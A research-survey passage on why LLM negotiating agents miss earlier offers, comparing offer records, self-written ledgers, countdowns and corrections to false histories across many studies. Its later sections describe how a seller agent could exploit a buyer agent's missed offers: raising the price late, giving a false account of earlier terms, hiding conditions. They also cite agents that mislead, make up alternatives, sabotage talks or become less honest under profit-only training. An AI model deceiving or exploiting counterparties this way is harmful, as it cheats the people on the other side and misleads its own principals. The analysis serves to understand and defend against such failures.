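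Some experimental systems show less than this. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, the prompt contains the full dialogue, followed by a line with the latest offer. In the invented sale, that line would show only the $11,200 offer. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiations among several agents, lists each past proposal with its author, the votes and the outcome. But when an agent proposes or votes, it sees only the most recent rounds, with a tag marking where the software left out earlier ones. A record meant to prevent missed offers has to include every offer that is still open, however old.

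Ranking offers by past success would not be a safe way to shorten the list, because an offer that nobody has signed has no results yet. The agents in *TradeWar* (2026) negotiate trade agreements, and their software stores the proposed terms, whether the parties signed, and what happened afterwards. It favours records with good results, which makes sense for learning from old deals but could leave out unsigned offers.

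Deleting the previous version also matters. Otherwise, turn 31 could follow dozens of nearly identical lists, most of them out of date. In Wang and Sun's look-up tests, models often returned outdated values from this kind of text.

### Offers as commands

The most exact records come from software commands, or tool calls, like those in the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues. Agents use one command to propose a price, another to accept or reject the other side's offer, and a third to send an ordinary message. The software logs each command as it runs.

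Such a log can still leave out part of a deal. The command for making an offer has a field for the price and another for a "side offer". A seller could enter $10,400 in the price field and mention free delivery only in a message. The log would then show the right price but omit the free delivery, which later costs the company money.

In *GenCoord* (2026), two agents discuss in ordinary language how to divide tasks, and put each binding proposal inside a structured marker. The other agent can accept by referring to that proposal or submitting a matching one. In TERMS-Bench, a language model writes a message around the simulated opponent's fixed price and is instructed to repeat that price exactly. A company can't use the TERMS-Bench method with a real seller, because it doesn't control what the seller writes.

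Models also get required formats wrong. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on business-school negotiation exercises, both sides had to submit their final terms in a fixed format. Without repairs, 68.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's submissions and 61.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were valid. The invalid ones often contained the correct terms with some added explanation. These were final agreements, but offers could also be lost from the record if software discards those it can't parse.

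The log also has to cover both sides. When de Avila-Armenta and colleagues reconstructed individual negotiations from their tournament, they could show only the language model's offers. The opponent's offers had appeared in the model's prompts, but the software hadn't saved them separately. A log like that would be of little use for finding missed offers, which usually come from the other side.

### Offers extracted from ordinary text

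If the seller writes ordinary emails, a language model can find the offers in them by reading each new message alongside the current record and filling in a form. This should be easier than finding the turn-9 offer at turn 31, because the model records each offer while it is the newest text.

The model can still misread a message. "We sold one for $10,400 last month" contains a price but no offer, and "I could probably do $10,400" might be an offer. Bergemann and colleagues call this kind of automatic reading unreliable, though they don't report an error rate.

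If the model makes an extraction error, such as recording the $10,400 at turn 9 without the delivery terms, the software will repeat the error in every later prompt. The agent may then rely on the incomplete record rather than the transcript, which still contains the seller's words.

Rules for filling gaps can also introduce errors. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, agents don't have to repeat every term of a deal, because the software fills in missing terms from an earlier offer. But if the seller wrote only "$10,900" at turn 30, a similar rule could copy "delivery included" from turn 9, even though the seller now wanted another $300 for delivery.

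To limit these risks, the software can store the seller's exact words with each entry and mark doubtful terms as unconfirmed, so that the agent can ask the seller to confirm them. The two companies could also keep one record together, which would expose disagreements earlier. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of shared records between organisations, suggests that such records may help participants who join late or return after an interruption, but it did not measure this benefit.

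### Notes that the model writes itself

An agent can also keep its own list of offers. This needs no special commands and works with any seller, but a model that overlooks an offer in the transcript may also leave it off the list.

A replication study, *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), used a simple version in which the agent, before proposing a deal, had to review the history and calculate its own score for every deal suggested so far. This draws attention to old offers, but the agent still has to find them. *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark about privacy in negotiations, mixes the two approaches with a prompt that includes the agent's five latest notes, the last ten messages and the current status of each agent's proposal.

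Zhu and colleagues built a more detailed system for *PieArena*, in which the model runs two private steps before each message. In the state-tracking step, it reads the transcript and its previous notes, then records what each side has offered and the other side's best complete offer so far. It also records what the other side probably cares about most, and must label its guesses as guesses. In the planning step, it uses these notes to choose a goal and tactics for its next message. Under one planning rule, which closely fits the invented sale, the agent should resist a worse proposal by pointing to the other side's earlier, better one.

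The researchers tested state tracking alone and both steps together in a job negotiation where each model bargained with a copy of itself. They measured the joint gain, or how much better off the two sides were in total than if they had walked away. State tracking alone significantly raised the joint gain for 3 of 12 models. With both steps, 6 of 12 improved.

The table shows the effect size for some of these models. A value of 1 means that every negotiation with the added steps produced a larger joint gain than every negotiation without them, and 0 means no overall difference.

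| Model | State tracking only | State tracking and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.88 (significant) | 0.77 (significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.54 (significant) | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 (significant) | 0.56 (significant) |
| Grok-3 | 0.22 | 0.78 (significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.71 (significant) |
| GPT-5 | 0.00 | −0.09 |

Grok-4.1-Fast's whole improvement came from state tracking, while Claude Opus 4.5 didn't clearly improve until it also had a plan. Zhu and colleagues didn't test planning alone, so the plan may have worked only because it drew on the state-tracking notes. GPT-5 didn't improve, probably because it already did well in this task.

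None of these figures counts missed offers. *PieArena* negotiations last at most six rounds, so there are few old offers to forget, and the notes also cover the other side's priorities. Better guesses about those priorities could explain the larger joint gain even if the agents remembered every offer without help.

The invented sale is mostly about price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *PieArena* includes a negotiation over the price of a property, in which GPT-5 was the buyer, business students were the sellers, and the two sides had $200,000 to divide between them. GPT-5 gained an average of $116,279 without the two steps and $124,824 with them. With 34 negotiations in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

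The extra text may also make some models worse at valuing their own deals. In negotiations over several terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calculated the value of its own deal 80.0% of the time without the added steps and 56.8% with them. Grok-3-mini's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 62.5%, while the strongest models stayed accurate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the additional notes and plans overloaded the weaker models.

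### What happened when agents saw the time left

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) is one of the closest tests of supplying a true state, in this case the time remaining. Pairs of agents negotiated a job contract within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Every agent learned the total time at the start. In half of the negotiations, the software also put the seconds remaining in front of each message from the other side.

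With GPT-5.1, this raised deals from 12 of 300 (4%) to 97 of 300 (32%). The agents made offers of about the same value either way, but the share they accepted rose from 0.6% to 4.5%. When the limit was a number of turns instead of seconds, they closed at least 98% of deals, so they were able to reach agreement.

This experiment concerns time rather than offers. An agent had no clock, so the countdown gave it information that the transcript didn't contain. It could roughly estimate the time left, because it knew the software counted each message at 150 words a minute. But an offer is already in the transcript in plain words. Supplying the countdown is therefore more like restoring an offer that the software had cut than repeating one that the agent could still read. The conversations were also short, averaging about 630 words with this model.

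Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a sentence urging the agents to act because the deadline was approaching. The sentence contained no number but led to more deals than the countdown did, so information was not the only thing that mattered. A list of open offers might likewise affect an agent's behaviour partly by making it more inclined to close a deal. Researchers could test this by comparing an accurate list with a general reminder to consider earlier offers.

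The benefit also depended on the model. Five of the ten model configurations closed significantly more deals with the countdown. GPT-4.1's deal rate rose from 44.7% to 72.0%, while that of Qwen3-8B, a small model run without extended reasoning, stayed at about 31%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals in any version of the experiment, so its results show little about how well it tracks time.

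In a later round of tests, the researchers also asked agents to estimate the remaining time themselves, which allows a comparison between a supplied state and one the model works out. Each percentage comes from 300 negotiations.

| Model | Total time given once | Agent estimates time left | Software shows time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
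| GPT-5 mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Two models did best when given the true time remaining, but GPT-5.1 did better with its own estimates. Perhaps estimating made it think about the deadline, whereas it could overlook a number it was given. In a separate test, repeating the original time limit at every turn, without updating it, helped all three models less than the countdown did.

### A ledger that worked and a digest that didn't

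Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, compared notes that agents wrote themselves about the negotiation with a summary of it compiled by software. Five agents bargained over a regulation for up to 15 turns. At each turn, one agent chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave, and gave a short reason. If the agents didn't agree, a public authority decided the outcome. Each agent's prompt included only the moves from the last five turns.

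Some agents kept a private ledger with five fields, which they updated before acting: their own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state, their view of the opponents, and the open issues. Across four models and three scenarios, agents with the ledger reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs, compared with 1 of 180 for agents with neither the ledger nor extended reasoning.

The ledger helped some models more than others. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached agreement in 43 of 45 runs and GPT-5.2 in 25 of 45. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning instead of the ledger produced no agreements in 135 runs. Neither a private space for free-form thinking (15 runs with Gemini) nor notebooks with more general headings (60 runs) helped.

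Andric then replaced the ledger with a read-only digest for Gemini agents, in which the software listed how far each party had softened its position and how many turns remained. None of the 15 runs ended in agreement, and the agents made a counterproposal on all 225 of their turns. In the same scenario, all 15 runs with the ledger had reached agreement.

From this and the other tests, Andric concludes that agents must write the negotiation state themselves for it to help. If that held for offers, it would count against ground-truth injection. But the comparison doesn't establish that conclusion, because the agents' notes and the supplied digest differed in content as well as in who wrote them. The paper's abstract calls the digest "the same notes supplied ready-made", but the digest had no list of open issues and no assessment of the opponents.

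The digest was also almost empty, because every agent made only counterproposals and there were no concessions to list. An accurate report that nobody has conceded gives an agent little reason to concede first. In the invented sale, the record would instead show a good offer that the agent could accept immediately. A fairer test of who should write the notes would give one group of agents a complete ledger compiled by software, with the same five fields.

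More agreements aren't necessarily better for the people the agents represent. Andric's scenarios have no payoffs, and a program labelled the outcomes by counting moves such as concessions near the end. Andric presents the ledger as proof that agreement was possible, not as a recommended fix, and notes that agents given the ledger compromised more often than human negotiators do. A buyer's agent that compromises almost every time could easily agree to the $11,200.

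### The missing experiment

A search of research preprints found no experiment that compares the number of missed offers with and without an offer record in the prompt. One may exist, but for now the evidence for supplying the record is indirect, and it is stronger for some errors than for others.

Supplying the true record works best for truncation losses, because it restores what the software has cut. Kwon's notes that kept the original purchases helped models in the same way.

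For an in-context miss, the record repeats text the model could already read, but puts it in a better place with less competing text around it. In the maths test from *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, a copy at the end of the text was enough. The record also keeps the speaker, price and delivery terms together on one line, so the model should be less likely to attach a price to the wrong speaker. Clearly marking an offer as withdrawn should also make an agent less likely to accept it. Both expectations are reasonable, but none of the experiments above tested them.

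Other results suggest that the correction will be incomplete. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, repeating every instruction at the end only partly restored GPT-4o's performance. The earlier conversation was still in the prompt, as an agent's false claim about delivery would be. Yao and colleagues used a "full-transparency" version of their resource game to test whether private information was the main obstacle to coordination. They concluded that it wasn't, and that the agents struggled mainly to form joint plans and carry them out.

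## Why do errors remain when the true record is in the prompt?

An agent has to do two things with an old offer: retrieve it from the prompt and then act on it. Let m be the probability that the agent fails to retrieve an open offer when a decision depends on it, and let u be the probability that it fails to use an offer it has retrieved. The total probability of an error is then:

error = m + (1 − m)u

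Suppose the agent fails to retrieve 10% of offers (m = 0.10) and fails to use 8% of those it retrieves (u = 0.08). These values are invented because no published study appears to measure either rate for offers. The total error rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.08, or 17.2%. If an offer record cuts m to 0.01, the total falls to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.08, or 8.9%. The record eliminates nine-tenths of the retrieval failures but only about half of all errors, and even a record that cut m to zero would leave an error rate of 8%.

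The example assumes that the record does not change u. A clear list at the end of the prompt could make the agent more likely to use an offer, but it could also make the agent hold out for a better one. If u rose from 8% to 16.4%, the record's whole benefit would disappear.

### Measuring the two failures separately

A recall probe gives a rough estimate of m, and the agent's behaviour gives the total error. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) applies this kind of test to a rule that a model has to follow throughout a conversation. A grader labels each response as compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant, and the model lists its active instructions in response to a separate prompt. If the model lists the rule correctly but breaks it anyway, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. With offers, the probe would tend to underestimate m, because an agent may recall an offer only when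 asked about it.

Researchers can also look for the difference inside a model. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight open models in dialogues about bookings and similar services. The user states requirements over several turns, and the model writes a database query. When a query left out a requirement, the researchers used a simple classifier to estimate from the model's internal state whether it was treating the requirement as active. They then gave the model the requirement's name and tested whether it favoured the correct value over the alternatives. If the model passed both checks, they called the omission a "deployment" failure, meaning that the information was available but didn't reach the query.

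A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters left out 687 requirements, and 197 of these omissions (29%) were deployment failures. In 230 cases the classifier found no sign that the requirement was active, in 38 the model favoured a wrong value, and 222 were unclear. So this model failed to use information almost as often as it seemed to have lost it. These omissions are only loosely comparable to missed offers, because a query should include every requirement, whereas a negotiator has to judge whether an old offer is worth taking.

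*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) comes closer to measuring the errors that remain when the true record is in the prompt. It tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on formatting rules, such as a word limit, which a simulated user later changed or withdrew. With the conversation alone, the model followed 79.9% of the rules in force. When software also added a correct list of those rules to every prompt, the model followed 87.7% and still broke about 12%. Some of these failures probably have nothing to do with memory, since a small model may be bad at keeping to a word limit even when the limit is in its prompt.

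Pan and colleagues found that negotiating agents in their games also made errors when the current state was in the prompt. The researchers didn't run a version without that state, so its effect on the error rate is unknown.

### Revealing each side's projects

Yao and colleagues tested whether better information would fix the errors in their resource game. They put both agents' complete project details (the resources each project needs and the points it earns) in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini then played 120 four-round games. The table compares these games with ordinary ones between the same two models, where each agent knew only its own projects.

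| Measure | Projects private | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which orders exceeded the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best possible joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with incompatible beliefs about the game | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Rounds with an equal split that cost the pair points | 5.0% | 1.7% |
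| Poor plans that the pair repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

The fall in incompatible beliefs is good evidence for supplying facts directly. Agents could already describe their projects to each other, and across the study they did so in more than half of rounds. Yao and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on facts in the system prompt than on the same facts in a partner's message.

The rate of abandoned agreements barely changed when the researchers revealed each side's projects, but they did not supply a list of past offers. One agent, for example, promised to take 8 units of wood and then ordered 10. The added text would have described the partner's projects without mentioning that promise. The result therefore doesn't show that a list of offers and agreements would fail. Abandoned agreements also include promises that agents broke on purpose, which a list might not prevent.

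The test was also too small to rule out a useful improvement. With 480 rounds per version, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 5.4 percentage points to a rise of 3.4 if the rounds were independent. A fall of 5.4 points would eliminate more than a third of abandoned agreements. The correct interval is probably wider, because rounds in the same game influence each other.

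The increase in repeated plans is based on even less data. Yao and colleagues counted repetition only after rounds that stayed within the supply but fell short of the best result, and only in games where the projects stayed the same. Together, the six pairings in the main study produced 339 such rounds, or about 57 each. The researchers attribute the increase to agents with full information settling on a plan early and not reopening it. An offer record could have a similar effect if an agent treated the best offer on the list as good enough and stopped looking for a better one, but this test can't show whether it would.

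The choice of models also limits the result. In the paper's results for games where goals conflict most, this pair earned 74.0% of the maximum joint reward, while Qwen paired with Claude 4.5 Sonnet earned 63.8%. This contradicts the paper's description of the pair as the weakest combination of two different models in those games, which would have made it a hard test for the remedy.

### Accurate beliefs, poor bargains

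*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* gives a clearer example of agents failing to benefit from information they had. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and trade-in value. Informed agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted and advice on using it, such as demanding a concession in return for anything the other side badly needed.

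Sellers with this list did no better than sellers without it. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's average rose from 0.650 to 0.719, although the buyer had no list. Given the standard errors, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain is unlikely to be. The share of negotiations without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%.

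Informed agents identified most of the other side's main priorities in their private reasoning, so ignorance doesn't explain the remaining errors. Sellers tended to move their offers toward what they thought the buyer wanted without gaining on their own priorities in return. The final price was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price.

The researchers then required both agents to write a plan before each offer, naming one thing to concede and one to demand in return. Among informed pairs, the share that reached no deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals reached were no more efficient. With 100 negotiations in each group, the rise in failures could be due to chance, but the plans clearly didn't solve the problem.

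The main experiment used Qwen3-235B. A repeat with DeepSeek-R1 gave a similar result for informed sellers. The buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016, a loss well within what chance could produce. Both models date from 2025, so stronger models may do better.

The experiment doesn't test an offer record, because every version included the latest offer. Its task was also harder than the one in the invented sale, because the car agents had to design trades across ten terms, while the buyer's agent only has to notice that $10,400 is less than $11,200. Once that offer is in the prompt, u could be much lower than these results suggest.

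### When true information changes the strategy

More information can also lead agents to bargain harder. *Who Should Know What?* compared ten models in three kinds of market. In one version, agents received only rough information about the other side, such as which resource it preferred, and in another they received its exact values. Each model played against copies of itself.

In both versions of the trading game, every prompt included the current offer and the complete conversation, so agents had the true state of the talks. Exact values lowered the total gain of GPT-6 Sol agents from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised that of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72.1% to 85.6%.

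GPT-6 Sol's agents used the exact values to make more counteroffers that raised their own gain while lowering the pair's total. In markets where the second agent had more room to do this, the number of these counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, while its partner's fell by 22.5. A company represented by the second agent would therefore have no reason to object, even though the pair did worse overall.

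In the auctions, hard bargaining prevented trades that would have helped both sides. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. When all of them knew one another's exact values and costs, sellers asked for more and, with most models, buyers offered less. With Claude Opus 5.5, the total gain fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1% because many bids no longer reached the asking price.

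In the third game, a seller with cost c and a buyer with value v haggled over a single price p. Each result scored 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)², which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side gets everything. Negotiations without a deal also scored 0. With up to six messages, supplying exact values lowered Grok 4.7's average score from 0.71 to 0.17, although the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 80% to 100%. The average score of the most balanced offer in each negotiation rose from 0.79 to 0.97, so the agents proposed good compromises but didn't settle on them. They seem to have failed to use these offers, although an agent may have turned down an even split because it expected to get more.

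Exact information also prevented some errors. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 5.6% of negotiations when it knew only that a profitable deal was possible, and in none when it knew both sides' values. When the trading game had ten resources instead of two, exact values improved the total for nine of the ten models. The study's confidence intervals don't account for how much a model's behaviour varies when it replays the same market, so small differences between models mean little.

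An offer record reveals less than these exact values, because it contains only what the other side has already said. But a record that highlights the seller's lowest price could still lead an agent to push for a lower one. In the invented sale, the buyer can safely try this, because a lower bid doesn't end the $10,400 offer. Normally a lower bid would end the offer, so having an accurate record could lead the agent to lose a good deal.

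### When the record and the transcript conflict

After turn 31, the transcript contains the agent's false claim that delivery was never included, although the record shows that it was. The software could leave the claim in place and add a correction, or rewrite the claim so that the agent's history looks correct.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, compared two similar edits in tasks without any bargaining. They took 319 saved runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from that point. The researchers changed the history that the new agent read but left the wrong value in the grid.

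One version added a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value. The new agent got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note. The other version rewrote the history as if the earlier agent had already entered the correct value, and the success rate fell from 50% with the unedited history to 44%. Both versions contained the correct value, but only the note indicated that the plan still needed fixing. The edits also differed in who supplied the value and where it appeared, so the false history may not account for the whole difference.

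For the invented sale, this result supports adding a correction that refers to the false claim. The seller has already read that claim. If the software instead rewrote the agent's copy of the message, the agent would have no reason to tell the seller about its mistake.

In a second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, agents completed fewer tasks when the record was false. The agents worked with everyday apps, and the researchers stopped each run just after the agent had changed a database. They then independently varied whether the change was really in the database and whether the history contained a success or failure message. When the change was missing, agents completed 28% of tasks after the false success message and 45% after the true failure message. When the change was present, they completed 38% after the false failure message and 49% after the true success message.

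The false failure message often led Claude Sonnet 5 to repeat the work. In tasks where the change added a database entry, the model added the entry again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after the true message. A buyer's agent might order a second machine if the record wrongly showed that its first order had failed. But the two messages differed in wording as well as truth. The failure message stated outright that no data had changed, which may have encouraged agents to try again.

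A correct record can also become out of date. The seller may withdraw the $10,400 offer by phone or sell the machine to another customer, and software that reads only the messages will still list the offer as open. Or, if the seller withdraws the offer at turn 32 and the agent replies before the software updates the record, the prompt will contain both the withdrawal and a row marked "open". The software should therefore finish each update before the agent replies, and the agent should ask the seller to confirm an old offer before telling the company that it has a deal.

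Older text can still influence a model when the prompt contains a correct and current record. Dokme and Heck studied what happens after a user replaces one value with another. They measured how much each mention influenced a model's answer by blocking the model's attention to that mention. At first, all eight models depended more on the new value. Four turns later, four models depended more on the old one, and the other four showed no clear difference. A record that the software renews at every turn should be harder to ignore than a correction the user makes once, but the experiment didn't test this.

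The record can also draw attention to an outdated term. Varshney and Yadav tested a list that included withdrawn rules under a heading telling the model not to follow them. The Llama model followed 38.0% of the withdrawn rules with this list, compared with 14.8% when the list contained only the rules in force and 13.0% with no list. Marking an offer as withdrawn might therefore make a small model more likely to accept it. Software could avoid this risk by listing only open offers, but the agent would then lose a reminder of what the seller had been willing to concede. Larger models may not need this precaution.

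### Conditional and vague offers

A record with fixed fields can lose the connection between terms. In one car negotiation, a buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it could include accessories but needed the trade-in back at $5,000. Under the study's rule for filling in missing terms, the seller's counteroffer combines the 15% down payment with the $5,000 trade-in. The agents stated both numbers, but the buyer had offered 15% only in return for the $7,000 allowance.

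Suppose the seller in the invented sale had written, "$10,400 with delivery, if you also take our service contract." A row with "$10,400, delivery included, open" would omit the condition. The agent might tell the company that it could buy the machine alone at that price, then accuse the seller of backing out when the seller asked about the contract. A separate field for conditions would help, as long as the software also recorded whether the buyer had met them.

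Vague offers cause a different difficulty. If the seller writes that it could go "a bit above ten thousand, depending on timing", any number in the price field would be a guess. Even if the record keeps the exact words, the agent still has to decide whether they are an offer and what to ask next. It could easily get this wrong, and the error would count toward u rather than m.

### Can better models or training lower u?

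Varshney and Yadav provide direct evidence that training can help, but only for small models and formatting rules. Their first attempt taught the Llama model to write out the current rules before answering, but not to obey changes to them. On familiar kinds of rules, it wrote the list exactly right in 92% of turns. Yet it followed 25.8% of the withdrawn rules, up from 11.0% before training.

Training the model on pairs of its own responses then cut the rate to 4.2%. In most pairs, the worse response followed a withdrawn rule and the better one didn't. On a harder test that included unfamiliar kinds of rules, the rate was 9.4%, lower than the 14.8% for the untrained model with a correct list. The same training could use pairs in which one reply overlooks an open offer and the other takes it into account.

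The improvement was limited. On the harder test, the trained model followed 83.4% of the rules in force, fewer than the untrained model followed when given the correct list, and it completed only 37.0% of conversations without an error. The training also lowered its scores on some other tests of following instructions.

Larger models may also be better at deciding which information is current. Dokme and Heck used pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue showing which one applied. A model got credit only if it chose correctly in both dialogues, so a model that gave the same answer in both scored zero. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 2.7% of pairs and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 72.1%.

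Another approach is to correct the model's action instead of its prompt. Dokme and Heck built a controller that reads the model's internal state and edits the database query where a requirement seems to be missing or wrong. Across five models, it raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8% to 62.1%, but the share of completed tasks rose only from 27.2% to 37.1%. The controller also needs access to the model's internal state, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

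Error rates differed widely between recent models in Pan and colleagues' games, which suggests that a company can also reduce errors through its choice of model. However, those rates don't separate m from u.

A more capable model won't necessarily reach better deals for both sides, because exact values led some of the strongest models to make demands that lowered the total gain. For the simpler task of accepting a good open offer, lowering u and supplying the record should work well together. With the invented values above, training that cut u from 8% to 2% would result in an error rate of 11.8% without the record and 3.0% with it.

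## Could an opposing agent exploit missed offers, and what would stop it?

When the buyer's agent overlooks the turn-9 offer in the invented sale, the $800 it loses goes to the seller, so the seller may have a reason to encourage such errors. Suppose the seller can send messages but can't read the buyer's instructions or change its software. The seller gains if the buyer's agent forgets a concession, accepts a false account of what the two sides agreed, or overlooks a condition.

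A seller can profit from a forgotten concession without lying. If it offered $10,400 earlier, it can ask for $11,200 at turn 30 and wait to see whether the buyer mentions the lower price. Lying about the earlier offer is riskier because the buyer can check the transcript. The seller can also profit from a forgotten condition by stating once that the price requires a service contract, then not mentioning the contract again until it sends the invoice.

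### What a missed offer is worth to the seller

If each miss costs the buyer $800, the seller gains an average of $48 per sale (0.06 × $800) at the invented miss rate of 6% used earlier. It gains this from chance misses, without causing any. A tactic that raised the miss rate to 20% would increase the average gain to $160 per sale, which is $112 more.

A gain of $48 is small for one machine, but it adds up for a supplier that deals with many automated buyers. According to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale. Over 1,000 sales like the invented example, a 6% miss rate would move $48,000 from the buyers to the seller.

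Asking for more also carries a risk, because a buyer who remembers the old offer may walk away in annoyance. Suppose the seller's reservation price is $10,000, so that it makes $400 on a sale at $10,400. Let r be the miss rate and w the probability that a buyer who notices walks away instead of insisting on the old price. Compared with settling at $10,400, the seller's average gain from asking for $11,200 is:

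800r − 400(1 − r)w

With a miss rate of 6%, the gain from asking for more disappears once more than about 13% of the buyers who notice walk away. With a miss rate of 20%, asking for more is profitable unless at least half of them do. A seller who learns that a particular company's agent often misses offers can therefore be much bolder with it. The formula leaves out any future business the seller loses by annoying its customers.

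### Has anyone exploited missed offers deliberately?

A search of research preprints found no experiment in which one agent deliberately exploited another's missed offers, though one may exist. Several studies show some of what such an attack would need.

One agent's errors can lead another to make offers that hurt itself. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), pairs of models divided $100 that belonged to one of them. In one game, GPT-4 offered a fair split, and GPT-3.5 replied with an exchange that the rules made impossible. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice but ended up offering most of its money, and GPT-3.5 accepted.

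In another game, Claude 2.1 had no money but accepted a deal in which GPT-3.5 would give it $30 in return for $10. It made this mistake even though agents were asked to restate their resources in every message.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest that someone could use such errors as an attack, but they didn't test this. GPT-3.5 was simply playing badly, and all the models in the study are now several generations old.

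They did test two deliberate tactics against GPT-4. A player that pretended to be desperate could raise its payoff by 20%. A player that was sly and insulting won 82% of the $100 games that had a winner. But its average payoff stayed at about $49, much the same as without the tactic, because some games ended with no deal, which is the risk w in the formula above.

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) tested whether one agent could sabotage a six-party negotiation over a project such as an airport, with five issues to settle. When every GPT-4 agent was willing to compromise, 81% of the games ended in a deal that enough parties could accept. The rate was 63% when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the talks, and 58% when they also told it which party to isolate. They ran each version only 20 times, so chance could explain either drop,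 although the isolated party also did worse in the final deals.

The saboteur did its damage by siding with powerful parties against its target, and the researchers didn't examine whether anyone forgot an offer. Their set-up would have made forgotten offers easy to exploit, because each agent saw only the last six contributions. With six parties speaking in turn, an offer dropped out of view after about one round. A party could then have denied making it, and the others would have had no text to check.

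A false account of the talks works only if the other agent believes it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured how readily agents trust each other. Five models bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In some negotiations, one agent knew both sides' reservation prices and the other knew only its own. GPT-5.2 then scored the informed agent's honesty and the other agent's credulity from 0 to 4.

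The informed agents scored between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Their uninformed partners scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, where 2 means evaluating claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them without challenge. Yet misleading their partners didn't get the informed agents the larger share. The uninformed agents captured 58% to 70% of the available gain because the informed agents moved toward the uninformed agents' demanding prices.

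Those misleading claims mostly concerned an agent's own limit, which its partner couldn't check. An agent can check a false claim about turn 9, but only if it looks for the offer and finds it. Six rounds are also too few to show much about memory, so the credulity scores are only loosely related to how readily an agent accepts a false history.

In one conversation in *Who Should Know What?*, a seller with a cost of 22.4 received three offers above that figure but falsely claimed that it wouldn't gain by accepting. The buyer then relied on this claim in its own explanation. If the buyer's agent in the invented sale similarly relied on a false claim about delivery, the transcript would contain two recent statements contradicting the turn-9 offer, one of them by the agent itself.

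Models also make up facts while bargaining. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some falsely claimed to have alternatives to the deal, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so most often.

An agent that spots a weakness won't necessarily exploit it. The informed agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* understood their partner's priorities and still failed to profit from them. But an agent's owner can tell it to test the buyer's memory by raising the price late in the talks, so the agent doesn't need to discover the tactic itself.

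An agent could also learn to exploit its opponent through training, without any such instruction. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model as a seller and rewarded it only for its own profit. With one of their two training methods, the average sale price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The training also made the seller less honest. A seller trained against forgetful buyers might learn to raise its price late in a negotiation, but nobody has tested this.

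### Would the company notice?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that people may not notice when their agent bargains badly. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. In two of the four versions of the market, the software randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large given the average price of about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

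Participants nevertheless rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic didn't make the market adversarial, and its report doesn't give the number of missed offers. Haiku may have done worse for other reasons, such as asking for less at the start. The result still matters for detecting an attack, because a company that relies on customer complaints or satisfaction surveys could lose money to missed offers for a long time without knowing it.

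### Attacks on the record

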